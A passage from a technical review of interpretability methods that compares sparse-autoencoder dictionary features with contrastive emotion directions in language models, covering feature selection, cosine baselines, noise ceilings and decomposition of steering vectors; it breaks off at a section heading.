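The fourth procedure tests directly whether the model uses a feature, whereas the first three can all select features it doesn't use. Shu, Singh and ElSherief applied the fourth procedure in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* to two versions of Gemma 2, four of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.1 8B. They combined four datasets in which people had labeled the emotions in their own accounts, giving 9,870 texts labeled as anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise or disgust. They put each text into the prompt "In this text: [input text], the emotion implied is:" and compared the model's scores for the six emotion words.

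They recorded feature activations at the last token of the prompt, at every layer, and narrowed the features down in four steps.

The selection procedure first dropped features that were active on fewer than 1% of the texts. For each emotion, it then kept the features whose average activation on that emotion's texts was in the top 10%.

Second, they ablated each remaining feature on its own and measured how much the score for each emotion word changed.

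Third, they checked whether the effect was specific to an emotion. If $w_e$ is the effect of a feature on the score for emotion $e$, its share of the total effect is

$$p_e = \frac{|w_e|}{\sum_{e'} |w_{e'}|}$$

and the normalized entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_e p_e \ln p_e$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 for a feature that affects only one emotion and 1 for a feature that affects all six equally. For example, a feature that changes the score for fear by 2.0 and each of the others by 0.1 has an $H$ of about 0.46. Shu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that divides the features into two groups by entropy, rather than choosing a cutoff by hand, and kept the low-entropy group.

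Fourth, they ranked these features by effect and ablated the top one, then the top two together, and so on up to 30. They kept the smallest number of features at which the combined effect leveled off.

This left an average of 3.3 features per layer for each emotion. The features were mostly in the middle and later layers, and their effects increased towards the end of the model.

These features have the strongest evidence of affecting the model's answer, but the procedure has limitations. If two features have the same effect, ablating either one may change very little, and both may be dropped. Because $H$ uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses fear can look as selective as one that promotes it. The task is also narrow, so a feature near the end of the model that only makes the word "fear" more likely would score very well, even if it had no effect on how the model writes a frightened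 character.

### Different procedures find different kinds of features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, provide some evidence that the choice between activation and ablation matters. They scored random features from Gemma 2 on whether the words a feature promotes match the words that activate it, and on whether amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce those words. Few features scored highly on both. Features in the first half of the model mostly did well on the first measure, and those in the last third mostly did well on the second. They didn't study emotions, but a similar split for grief seems plausible, with some features detecting grief in a user's message and others making the model's own writing sound grieving.

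Selecting features by activation favors those that detect emotion in the input, while selecting by ablation favors those that affect the output. Jeong found that contrastive directions also differ depending on whether the model is reading or writing emotional text. If a researcher compares a direction from reading with features chosen by ablation, a low cosine similarity may only reflect the difference between reading and writing.

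The number of features also matters when testing whether a contrastive direction lies in the subspace spanned by the selected decoder directions, because even a random vector has some component in that subspace. For $k$ linearly independent decoder directions in an $n$-dimensional residual stream, the cosine between a random vector and its projection onto their span is about $\sqrt{k/n}$.

| Study | Selected features | Dimensions of the residual stream | Cosine for a random vector |
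|---|---|---|---|
| *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* | 310 for all emotions | 1,152 | 0.52 |
| *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* | 1,277 per emotion | 3,584 | 0.60 |
| *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Gemma 2 9B) | about 3 per layer per emotion | 3,584 | 0.03 |

A cosine of 0.6 would be far above chance for the three features chosen by ablation, but no better than chance for the 1,277 chosen from emotion words. The full set of 8,249 probably spans the whole residual stream, which would make the test meaningless.

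### How selection can make agreement circular

A researcher can reasonably look for a grief feature by picking the dictionary feature with the highest cosine to a contrastive grief direction, but that cosine can't also serve as evidence that the two methods agree, because it is the highest of many thousands. In 1,152 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.03 in size, but the best match among 16,384 random vectors would be about 0.12. Real decoder directions aren't random, so the correct baseline may be higher.

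Selecting features with the same labeled texts is a less obvious version of the same problem. Each activation equals the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error, so subtracting the two averages cancels the constant $b$ and leaves

$$v_e = \sum_i \Delta f_i \, d_i + \Delta\varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta f_i$ is the difference in the average activation of feature $i$ between the two sets of texts, and $\Delta\varepsilon$ is the difference in the average error. If the decoder directions have equal length, the features with the largest $\Delta f_i$ contribute most to $v_e$. Choosing features by $\Delta f_i$ is therefore far from independent of $v_e$. It favors features that point the same way as $v_e$, though a match isn't guaranteed because the other features and the error also contribute.

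Grief texts set in hospitals would give a hospital feature a large $\Delta f_i$ and also shift $v_e$ toward hospital content. Both methods would then seem to have found grief, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

Sun, Li and colleagues choose features in this way. This is fine for steering, which is their purpose, but their features would be a poor test of a contrastive direction computed from the same prompts. Shu and colleagues compare steering through their features with steering along contrastive directions, using test texts from the same collection they used to select the features. This overlap is milder, and they also test on two outside datasets, which gives a fairer comparison.

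Selecting features by their descriptions or by emotion words is more independent of the contrastive direction, because it doesn't require the direction's labeled texts. If a researcher selects features because ablating them changes the model's answer to a question, those features have an advantage in any steering test that uses a similar question. The researcher should give the contrastive direction the same opportunity for tuning, for instance by choosing its layer and strength on the same data.

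The best solution is to use three separate sets of texts: one to compute the direction, one to select the features, and one to test whether the direction and features agree. Splitting at random isn't enough if the same topics appear in every set. Sofroniew and colleagues' stories cover 100 topics, so a researcher repeating their design could use 40 topics for the direction, 30 for selection and 30 for testing. Any thresholds should also come from the selection set. Ideally, the test set would also come from a different source, because stories written by one model may share clichés across topics.

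Repeating the whole selection with shuffled emotion labels would also help. It would show how many features pass by chance and how well those features match the direction.

### Choosing a dictionary

Most of these studies use public dictionaries, mainly Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, its counterpart for Meta's Llama models. Shu and colleagues chose them because they cover every layer of models large enough to recognize emotions. As a result, six of their seven models are versions of Gemma.

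A layer often has several dictionaries, which differ in width (the number of features) and sparsity, usually reported as L0 (the average number of features active at once). *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) uses a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 16,384 features and an L0 of 173. For Gemma 2 9B, Presa and de Oliveira use one with 131,072 features and an L0 of 81.

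The sparsity of the dictionary strongly affects how many emotion features are found. Shu and colleagues ran their procedure on the Gemma 3 models with two dictionary settings, "big" and "small", where "big" lets more features be active at once. In the instruction-tuned 12B model, they found 518 emotion features with "big" and 161 with "small". The texts and the model were the same, so the count depends partly on the dictionary. The average effect of each fear feature was also about ten times as large with "small".

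The evidence on width is less clear. Shu and colleagues saw similar trends at two widths, but they used the narrower one for Gemma and the wider one for Llama, so they can't separate the effect of width from that of the model. Wu and colleagues varied the width within a model. At layer 7 of Llama, going from 32,768 to 131,072 features increased the English emotion space from 10,573 features to 13,107, but reduced the average number of features per emotion from 2,518 to 1,868. Their results for Gemma are harder to use because they list the wider dictionary as 131,072 features in the methods section but as 32k in the tables.

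A fixed activation threshold is hard to apply across models because the scale of activations can differ greatly. In one of Shu and colleagues' experiments, ablating the anger features at one layer reduced the activation of anger features at the next selected layer by an average of 2,157 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, but only 1.9 in Llama. Glover's thresholds of 5 and 1 would not be comparable between these two models. Decoder directions can also vary in length. Presa and de Oliveira found that every feature they checked in Gemma Scope had length 1, while those in Llama Scope ranged from 0.87 to 2.14, so equal activations can add very different amounts to the residual stream. Multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder direction corrects for this.

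Finally, the dictionary may come from a slightly different model from the one being studied. Presa and de Oliveira applied a dictionary trained on the base version of Llama to the instruction-tuned version. This may work well, but a researcher should check that the dictionary still reconstructs the activations accurately, especially on emotional text.

### When no feature turns up

A model may represent grief even if a search of the dictionary finds no grief feature. As Jørgensen and Hansen note, a dictionary isn't guaranteed to be a complete list of the model's features. McCann also cites evidence that repeating the training can produce a different set. A grief feature might exist at another layer or in a wider dictionary, or its description might be poor.

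A steering test can underrate a feature if the steering is too weak. Presa and de Oliveira first recorded several emotions in Llama, including craving and envy, as failures or partial successes. When they steered harder, craving and envy each rose from 5 or 6 successes out of 10 to 8. No single feature reliably produced joy or adoration, but combinations of features did. Llama can obviously write about joy, so the lack of a single joy feature is evidence about how this dictionary divides up the activations, but very weak evidence about whether the model represents joy.

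A missing feature is more informative if a contrastive direction for the same emotion works well on new texts at the same layer, because the activations must then contain information that distinguishes the emotion. Applying the direction to the reconstructed activations $\hat h$ can show whether the dictionary captures this information. If the direction still separates grief texts from other texts, the dictionary captures it, probably across several features. If the direction works only on the reconstruction error $h - \hat h$, the dictionary does not capture it.

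## Measuring the cosine between directions and features

A researcher who has a contrastive grief direction and a dictionary trained at the same layer can compute the cosine similarity between the direction and every feature in seconds. Yet no published study appears to report the cosine between an emotion's direction and the features for that same emotion. The measured values come from other concepts, such as languages and text formats, and from one comparison between emotion directions and a feature for risky code.

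Cosines are also easy to misread. If the best-matching feature has a cosine of 0.2, the direction could be mostly unrelated to the dictionary's features, or it could be an exact sum of 25 of them. To tell which, we need to know how much of the direction several features can reconstruct together, how high a cosine can get by chance, and the highest cosine possible given the noise.

### The procedure

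1. Compute the contrastive direction $v_e$ from activations at the dictionary's own layer, and divide it by its length.
2. Divide every decoder direction $d_i$ by its length as well.
3. Take the dot product of $v_e$ with each decoder direction. Each result is a cosine.
4. Record the highest cosine and the next ten or twenty, and look at the texts that activate those features.
5. For a set of $k$ features chosen beforehand, compute how much of the direction lies inside their span.

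For the last step, put the $k$ decoder directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$. The share of the direction's squared length inside their span is

$$s = \frac{\lVert P v_e \rVert^2}{\lVert v_e \rVert^2}, \qquad P = D\,(D^\top D)^{-1} D^\top$$

Here $P v_e$ is the closest vector to $v_e$ that one can make by adding multiples of the selected decoder directions. A share of 1 means that these multiples can reproduce $v_e$ exactly. For a random direction, the average share is $k/n$, or 0.6% for 25 features and 4,096 dimensions.

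That baseline holds only if the researcher chose the features without looking at $v_e$. Someone who takes the 25 of 131,072 features with the highest cosines would get a share of about 8% even if all the vectors were random.

When there are many emotions, it also helps to count how many different features appear as best matches. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares two ways of pairing features from two dictionaries, one that matches each feature to its nearest counterpart and one that requires one-to-one pairs. Features that matched better without the one-to-one requirement did so by sharing a counterpart with another feature. Sharing would probably also occur with 171 emotion directions, because several kinds of fear could all have the same best match.

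Projecting neutral components out of $v_e$ but not out of the decoder directions also limits the cosine between them. A feature whose decoder direction has 20% of its squared length along those components can't have a cosine above $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ with $v_e$.

### Encoder and decoder directions

The procedure uses decoder directions because they are displacements of an activation, as contrastive directions are. Encoder directions can give quite different answers.

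Suppose that a sadness feature has the decoder direction (1, 0) and a loss feature has (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. To detect sadness without responding to loss, the sadness feature needs an encoder direction perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), such as (0.8, −0.6). If the contrastive grief direction is the sum of the two decoder directions, (1.6, 0.8), its cosine is 0.89 with the sadness feature's decoder direction but only 0.45 with that feature's encoder direction.

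Decoder and encoder directions often give the same matches. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matches the features of Gemma Scope to those of another dictionary, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. Most features with a close match by one direction also had a close match by the other, but a smaller group matched a different feature when the direction changed. Because these comparisons are between dictionaries, we can't infer from them how often the choice would matter for an emotion direction.

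### How complete agreement can give a low cosine

Suppose a contrastive direction is the sum of $k$ decoder directions, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another:

$$v_e = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_k$$

The dot product of $v_e$ with any one of them is 1, because the other terms contribute nothing. The length of $v_e$ is $\sqrt{k}$, so

$$\cos(v_e, d_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The cosine is 0.32 for 10 features and 0.20 for 25. In both cases the features' span contains the whole direction, so the share $s$ is 1. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* finds roughly three features per layer for each emotion. If those features made up the whole direction in equal parts, the cosine would be about 0.55.

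Real features are seldom exactly perpendicular. If every pair of the $k$ features has the same cosine $\rho$, then the formula becomes

$$\cos(v_e, d_i) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives an idea of how large $\rho$ can be among closely related features. It compares features for words that begin with particular letters, such as "ac" and "ak". The median cosine between them was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in one of 131,072. If emotion features overlapped to the same extent, a sum of ten would have a cosine of 0.48 with each of them in the smaller dictionary and 0.33 in the larger one. Switching to a wider dictionary could therefore lower the best match by about a third, even though the features still covered the direction completely.

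Overlap also makes adding up squared cosines an unreliable way to measure the share of a direction that lies in the features' span. Projecting the direction onto the span gives the correct share. The two methods agree when the features are perpendicular, but for the ten overlapping features in the smaller dictionary, the squared cosines add up to about 2.3, and a share can't exceed 1.

### How high a cosine can get by chance

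In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, but the highest cosine between one direction and 131,072 random features would be about 0.07. A rough formula for this maximum, with $F$ features in $n$ dimensions, is $\sqrt{2 \ln F / n}$, which gives a slightly high estimate of 0.076. If a researcher repeats this search for 171 unrelated emotion directions, the highest of the 22 million cosines would be about 0.085.

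These numbers apply when vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. But activations vary far more along some directions than others, and both mean differences and decoder directions probably lean toward the directions with the most variation. If all the vectors effectively occupied only 400 of the 4,096 dimensions, the best random match would be about 0.22. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) reports an extreme case in a speech emotion classifier, where the embeddings of two unrelated recordings have a cosine of 0.713 unless one first subtracts the mean.

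A better baseline keeps the real activations but shuffles the emotion labels, preferably within each topic. The researcher then recomputes the direction and records its best match. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times gives the range of best matches to expect from random labels. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* uses 1,000 shuffles of this kind, but to test clusters of emotions rather than cosines.

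Shuffling destroys every difference between the groups of texts, including differences in setting and style, so it helps to also build some non-emotion directions with the same recipe. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that models probably also represent states such as hunger and fatigue. If a hunger direction matches a supposed grief feature as well as the grief direction does, the feature may represent suffering characters in general, or just the style of the stories.

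Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an even simpler control, used for steering. The researchers built directions from pairs of sentences that differ in some irrelevant way, such as whether a train is arriving at a station or leaving it. The same directions could provide a baseline for cosines.

### How high noise allows it to get

A direction computed from a limited number of texts contains random error, which lowers its cosine even with a feature that represents the emotion perfectly. To estimate this error, a researcher can split the texts in half, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine $r$ between the two directions.

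Suppose each half gives the true direction, with length 1, plus an independent error with squared length $\sigma^2$. In a space with many dimensions, the errors are nearly perpendicular to the true direction and to each other, so

$$r \approx \frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

Averaging the halves cuts the squared length of the error to $\sigma^2/2$. The cosine between the full-data direction and the true direction is then

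$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

With $r = 0.8$, this gives a ceiling of 0.94. If the best feature has a cosine of 0.3 with such a direction, noise in the texts explains very little of the gap between 0.3 and 1. Noise also limits how much of the measured direction can lie in the span of several features. Even if their span contained the whole true direction, it would capture only about $0.94^2$, or 89%, of the measured direction's squared length.

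The formula gives an upper limit because the two halves may share errors, which increases $r$. The halves should therefore differ in topic and ideally in writer, like the separate sets of texts used to select and test features.

In Kuli's study of Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, about a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions disappeared when the directions being compared had no speakers in common. Kuli used 800 recordings per emotion by ten speakers, and computed each direction as the mean activation for an emotion minus the mean for neutral speech. Kuli first computed the directions from all ten speakers, then from two separate groups of five. Kuli attributes the drop in similarity to the speakers' identities. Part of it may also come from the neutral recordings, since the directions from all ten speakers were all computed by subtracting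 the same neutral average.

The split also showed that the directions distinguish some emotions poorly. At layer 24, the two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, while anger and surprise directions from different speakers had a cosine of 0.60. The two happiness directions had a cosine of 0.60, and happiness and surprise had 0.59. Sadness was much more distinct, since the cosine between its two directions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion.

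By the formula above, the full-data directions for anger and happiness could have cosines of at most 0.89 and 0.87 with the true ones. These limits are fairly high, so the bigger problem is that the happiness and surprise directions are almost the same. A trained classifier could still distinguish the two emotions at that layer with 74% accuracy, where chance is 50%, so the activations evidently contain a difference that is mostly lost in the two averages. If a dictionary had separate features for happiness and surprise in a case like this, neither would be likely to match its contrastive direction well, and the directions would be the cause of the mismatch.

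Dictionary features also vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that, in the small language model Pythia-160M, features learned from different random starting points match less closely in larger dictionaries and when more features are active at once, and more closely after longer training. If a second dictionary exists for the same layer, repeating the search with it would show whether a low cosine is due to one unstable feature.

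### Measured values

The most useful measurements come from Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*. Xie gave Gemma 2 9B prompts with and without an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase or in German, and took the difference between the mean activations. To choose a feature, Xie looked for ones that were often among the most active at the end of prompts with the instruction, but not at the end of prompts without it. Xie made a similar comparison for step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, using worked examples instead of an instruction.

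The cosines were highest for text formats and most languages, and lowest for limits on answer length. Even at the highest cosines, the feature explains only about a quarter of the direction's squared length. The cosines may also be somewhat inflated, since both methods used the same kind of contrast between prompts. However, Xie's feature may not be the best match in the dictionary, so searching the whole dictionary could produce higher values.

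*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) makes a similar comparison with directions for personas, meaning the characters or traits a model can adopt. It trains one dictionary on two versions of a model, before and after additional training. The feature most responsible for the second version's bad behavior also had the highest cosine of any feature with the directions for a toxic persona (0.171) and for refusal (0.175). The paper notes that earlier work found values approaching 0.4, and suggests that its feature covers a broader persona than the directions do.

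The Claude Mythos Preview system card comes closest to measuring the cosine between emotion directions and emotion features. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, and computed emotion directions with the method of Sofroniew and colleagues. It then compared these directions with a feature that represents unsafe and risky code. The ten most similar directions were all for unpleasant, intense emotions, and the top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each had a cosine of 0.13 with the feature.

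| Comparison | Cosine | Share of squared length | Number of equal, perpendicular features that would give this cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase text (Xie) | 0.50 | 25% | 4 |
| Eight languages (Xie) | 0.30 to 0.52 | 9% to 27% | 4 to 11 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, Gemma 2 9B (Xie) | 0.35 | 12% | 8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, Gemma 2 2B (Xie) | 0.22 | 5% | 20 |
| Length of the answer (Xie) | 0.10 | 1% | 103 |
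| Toxic and refusal personas (*Delta-Crosscoder*) | 0.17 to 0.18 | 3% | 33 to 34 |
| Risky code and "enraged" (Anthropic) | 0.13 | 2% | 59 |

The last column is only a way to picture the size of each cosine. Nobody has shown that these directions are sums of that many features.

The cosine of 0.13 is probably above chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the best match between one feature and 171 random directions would be about 0.04, and lower in a larger model. But Anthropic gives no baseline from real activations, such as the typical best match for a feature unrelated to emotion. That all ten emotions are unpleasant and intense is also weaker evidence than it seems, because directions for similar emotions are similar, so a feature that resembles "enraged" will usually resemble "hateful" too.

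Anthropic uses the result to argue that the feature carries a negative connotation as well as the idea of risky code. This is a reasonable use of a small cosine, but it doesn't make the feature an emotion feature. The same dictionary has a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing, and its cosine with the "guilty" direction would be a much better test of whether the two methods agree. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, notes that the card also gives no such cosines for its concealment-related features, and proposes computing them as part of a dispute about what the emotion directions represent.

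The studies that found emotion features in public dictionaries don't report this cosine. Presa and de Oliveira, for example, tested their features by steering. The calculation should now be easy for Gemma 2. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, extended the earlier replication to six Gemma 2 models and released the directions for all 171 emotions. Gemma Scope provides dictionaries for the same family, so a researcher could compare the directions with the dictionary features without generating new stories.

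### What a cosine leaves out

A cosine measures how closely two vectors align, but not when a feature is active. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two features' decoder directions and the similarity of their activations can vary independently, even if the dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations perfectly. A feature could therefore point almost exactly along the grief direction but be active only on song lyrics.

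Later layers can also change the angle between two directions. For example, if they ignore the second coordinate, adding (0.6, 0.8) would have the same effect on the output as adding (0.6, −0.8), even though the two vectors have a cosine of −0.28. The paper therefore treats the similarity of effects as a third measure.

A low cosine isn't enough to rule a feature out. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains that two features in an earlier layer can each have a low cosine with a later feature but activate it when they occur together. For example, features for absence and family might together activate a feature for grief.

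A high cosine can also be misleading, because adding any vector that points partly along an axis will move the activation along that axis, whatever the vector represents. *Many Are My Names* (2026) corrects for this when it studies an axis that distinguishes a chatbot's usual character from its other personas. It adds random features, measures how far each one moves the activation along the axis in later layers, and fits a line that predicts this movement from the feature's cosine with the axis. It then counts only movement beyond the predicted amount as a feature's own contribution. The same correction would work for an emotion direction.

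### Comparing tables of similarities

A researcher can also correlate the two methods' tables of cosine similarities between emotions. With 171 emotions, each table contains 14,535 pairs, leaving out the diagonal, where each emotion has a cosine of 1 with itself. Shuffling the emotion names in one table gives a baseline for the correlation. Shuffling individual pairs would make the test too lenient, because all the pairs that involve grief, for example, depend on the same grief vector.

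Tables can match perfectly even if the vectors don't. If $Q$ is a rotation of the whole space, then

$$(Q v_a) \cdot (Q v_b) = v_a \cdot v_b$$

for any two emotions $a$ and $b$. Rotating every emotion direction leaves the table unchanged, but each rotated direction may be perpendicular to the original.

Something close to this happens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The directions for the current speaker's emotions are nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's emotions, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that the two full tables were highly similar. Grief is close to sadness and far from joy in both tables, although the model represents the two speakers' grief along different directions. If one method had found the first set of directions and the other method the second, comparing the tables would have suggested that the methods agreed, even though steering or predicting with the two sets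 could have given quite different results.

In Xie's experiments, most of the chosen features had a moderate cosine with the corresponding mean difference, but the pairwise cosines among the features differed from those among the mean differences. The mean differences for Bengali and Hindi had a cosine above 0.6, and those for uppercase and lowercase had one above 0.5. Most pairs of features had cosines close to zero, with a few exceptions such as Thai and Vietnamese, at 0.47. This may be because the mean differences include what the instructions have in common, while each feature represents something narrower. For emotions, a table of pairwise cosines that uses one feature per emotion could likewise fail to show how close grief and sadness are.

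A table from the dictionary should therefore use an emotion's whole pattern of feature activations, after subtracting the average pattern over all emotions. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* shows how much the processing matters. With unprocessed activations at layer 22, hope, joy and awe were the closest group, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.93, but love was also fairly close to the other emotions. When the study kept only the most distinctive features and turned them back into vectors, love moved far from the others, with an average cosine of 0.744.

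The tables for Gemma 2 models of different sizes correlate at above 0.99 in all nine comparisons that Hollowell planned in advance, but the earlier replication found much of that structure in the token embeddings alone. A match between a dictionary's table and the contrastive one would therefore tell us little about the layer in question unless the dictionary's table matched better than a table made from the embeddings.

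Hollowell also uses a stricter test that could be adapted to compare directions with features. The test fits a linear map from one model's emotion directions to another's, using four fifths of the emotions, and then checks where the map sends the rest. In every pair of models, the median held-out emotion landed closer to its own direction than to any of the other 170. But maps fitted to the token embeddings placed every held-out emotion correctly, so a dictionary could pass this test just by reflecting which words the stories use.

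## Breaking a contrastive direction into dictionary features

A grief direction that resembles no single feature may still be a sum of many features. A researcher can test this by writing the direction as a weighted sum of decoder directions plus a remainder. The weights show which features differ between the grief texts and the comparison texts, and the remainder shows how much of the difference the dictionary does not capture. No published study appears to have done this in full for an emotion. Most of the evidence comes from directions for behaviors such as refusing requests, though the algebra is the same.

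### The identity

Recall that a contrastive direction equals the contributions of the features plus a difference in average reconstruction error:

$$v_e = \sum_i \Delta f_i\, d_i + \Delta\varepsilon, \qquad \Delta f_i = \bar f_{i,e} - \bar f_{i,c}, \qquad \Delta\varepsilon = \bar\varepsilon_e - \bar\varepsilon_c$$

The bars are averages over the grief texts ($e$) or the comparison texts ($c$). The equation is exact because the error is defined as whatever the reconstruction gets wrong. Even an untrained dictionary would satisfy it, probably with most of the direction in $\Delta\varepsilon$, so the equation alone is no evidence that the features mean anything.

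The identity holds only if the researcher encodes each activation before averaging. Suppose a widowhood feature has a pre-ReLU value of 10 on a fifth of the grief texts and −5 on the rest. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the feature's average activation is 2. But the average pre-ReLU value is −2, so encoding the mean activation gives 0. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), which looks for features behind personality traits, appears to encode mean activations. For emotions, this would tend to hide features that respond only in particular contexts.

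Likewise, if the direction comes from activations averaged over each story's tokens, the researcher should encode every token and then average the feature activations. If the researcher has projected neutral components out of the direction, applying the same projection to every $d_i$ and to $\Delta\varepsilon$ keeps the equation exact.

### What the parts mean for an emotion

A feature has a positive weight $\Delta f_i$ if it is more active on the grief texts, as features for absence or widowhood might be, and a negative weight if it is more active on the comparison texts. If the comparison texts are joyful, a feature for celebrations could have a large negative weight in the grief direction. A feature for storytelling that is equally active on both sets has a weight of zero.

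Negative weights are unavoidable when each emotion is compared with the average over all emotions, as in the method used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each feature's weights then add up to zero across the emotions, so a feature with a positive weight for joy must have a negative weight for at least one other emotion.

The last term, $\Delta\varepsilon$, contains errors that differ systematically between the two sets of texts, since random errors mostly average out over many texts. These systematic errors may reflect a part of grief for which the dictionary has no feature. They may also arise because penalizing total feature activation during training tends to make activations too small, which produces an error that points partly along the decoder directions of the active features.

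Here is an example with invented numbers. The activations have four coordinates. The dictionary has three features, one along each of the first three coordinates, and no feature for the fourth.

| | Mean on grief texts | Mean on comparison texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence (first coordinate) | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Loneliness (second coordinate) | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Celebration (third coordinate) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
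| Error (fourth coordinate) | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 |

The grief direction is (3, 1, −2, 1), with a squared length of 15. The error accounts for 1/15 of that, or about 7%. The celebration feature accounts for 4/15, or 27%, even though it's less active on the grief texts. The sum of all three features has a cosine of 0.97 with the grief direction, but leaving out the celebration feature, which is the negative one, lowers the cosine to 0.82.

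### Why the encoder misreads a direction

Feeding $v_e$ into the encoder to see which features turn on would be much simpler, but it fails for reasons that Mayne, Yang and Mahdi explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Their main case was corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, rather than an emotion. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions about changes to its behavior and computed a contrastive direction from 290 pairs of opposite answers.

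When they encoded this direction, the strongest feature, number 4888, had an activation of 95.04. When they encoded a vector of zeros, its activation was 89.06. Four of the top five features were the same for both vectors. They repeated the test with directions for six other behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, and the top two features were the same every time.

The cause is the learned constant $a_i$ that the encoder adds for each feature. Ordinary activations contain a large default component, whatever the text is about. This component is strongly negative along feature 4888's direction, so the encoder learned a large positive constant to offset it. Activations from both sets of prompts contain the default component, so subtraction removes it from the contrastive direction, and the constant then turns the feature on by itself. Making the direction longer doesn't help, because scaling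 it can't restore the missing component.

This argument depends on the subtraction rather than the subject, so it should also apply to emotion directions. The size of the distortion is unknown because the default components and constants differ between layers and dictionaries.

The encoder also can't produce a negative weight, because its ReLU sets negative values to zero. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts and so should have negative weights. The other behaviors were similar. Among the 100 features with the largest differences for each behavior, between 44 and 58 had negative weights.

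Lost negative coefficients can also cause false positives. Feature 14004 was active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the direction points away from it. Feature 3517 has a cosine of −0.82 with 14004, so the direction also points toward 3517. The encoder therefore turned on 3517, even though it was rarely active on either set of prompts. Similarly, if a grief direction were computed against joyful texts, the encoder could turn on a gloomy-looking feature that none of the grief texts had activated.

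### Four repairs

| Method | Are negative weights possible? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Encode each text, then subtract the averages | Yes | The encoder detects the right features in each text |
| Approximate the direction with a few features and non-negative weights | No | A few features that all push toward the emotion explain the direction |
| Approximate the direction with a few features and signed weights | Yes | A few features explain the direction, whether they push toward the emotion or away from it |
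| Train a small new dictionary on activation differences | No, but it can learn a separate feature for "away from celebration" | The texts vary enough to separate the parts |

### Encoding the texts first

The first method computes the sum in the identity directly. Mayne and colleagues propose it because it encodes only ordinary activations and subtracts afterwards, which preserves negative weights. However, every difference includes the errors of two reconstructions.

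Conmy and Nanda had already tried this in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), using GPT-2 XL and a dictionary of 131,072 features. Their direction was the difference between two prompts, "I talk about weddings constantly" and the same sentence with "do not" added. Most of the features with large positive weights were easy to interpret, but few had much to do with weddings. Some were for "talk", "about" and words ending in "-ly". The shorter prompt needed a space as padding, and a feature for spaces had a weight of 64, about the same as the strongest wedding feature.

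A steering vector built only from the features that looked relevant on the positive prompt worked much worse than the original direction. Conmy and Nanda improved it drastically by adding, with negative weights, the three or five strongest features that were active only on the negative prompt, but they couldn't explain why this helped.

The same update comes closest to decomposing an emotion direction, in this case the activation on "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm". Conmy and Nanda encoded the "Anger" prompt and found that its strongest feature clearly represented anger and also worked well for steering. The feature contributed 16% of the summed feature activation on that prompt, but this isn't its share of the direction because it leaves out what "Calm" contributes.

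*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) gives a cleaner example, a refusal direction computed from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions in the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B. With a dictionary trained on chat data, the three largest weights were 1.55, 0.92 and −0.79. The two features with positive weights were active at the end of harmful requests, and the one with a negative weight was active at the end of harmless requests. The grief direction might not break up as neatly, because emotional stories differ from neutral ones in many more ways than harmful instructions differ from harmless ones.

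When a contrastive direction is computed from few texts, many of its feature weights are noise. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, computed differences from 50 pairs of answers for each of five behaviors, such as sycophancy and hallucination. A language model, using the features' descriptions, classified more than 93.6% of the positively weighted features as irrelevant to the behavior. Only 42.2% of the relevant features in the dictionary had a positive weight.

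These percentages count features regardless of their weights, so the irrelevant ones could still make up a small part of the direction's length. The descriptions may also be wrong. But 50 pairs evidently don't give a reliable list of features, and it would be better to keep only weights that are large compared with their variation across texts.

The emotion steering vectors in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* are fairly close to this method. Each is roughly the sum in the identity, limited to 50 features and without the error term.

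### Approximating the direction with a few features

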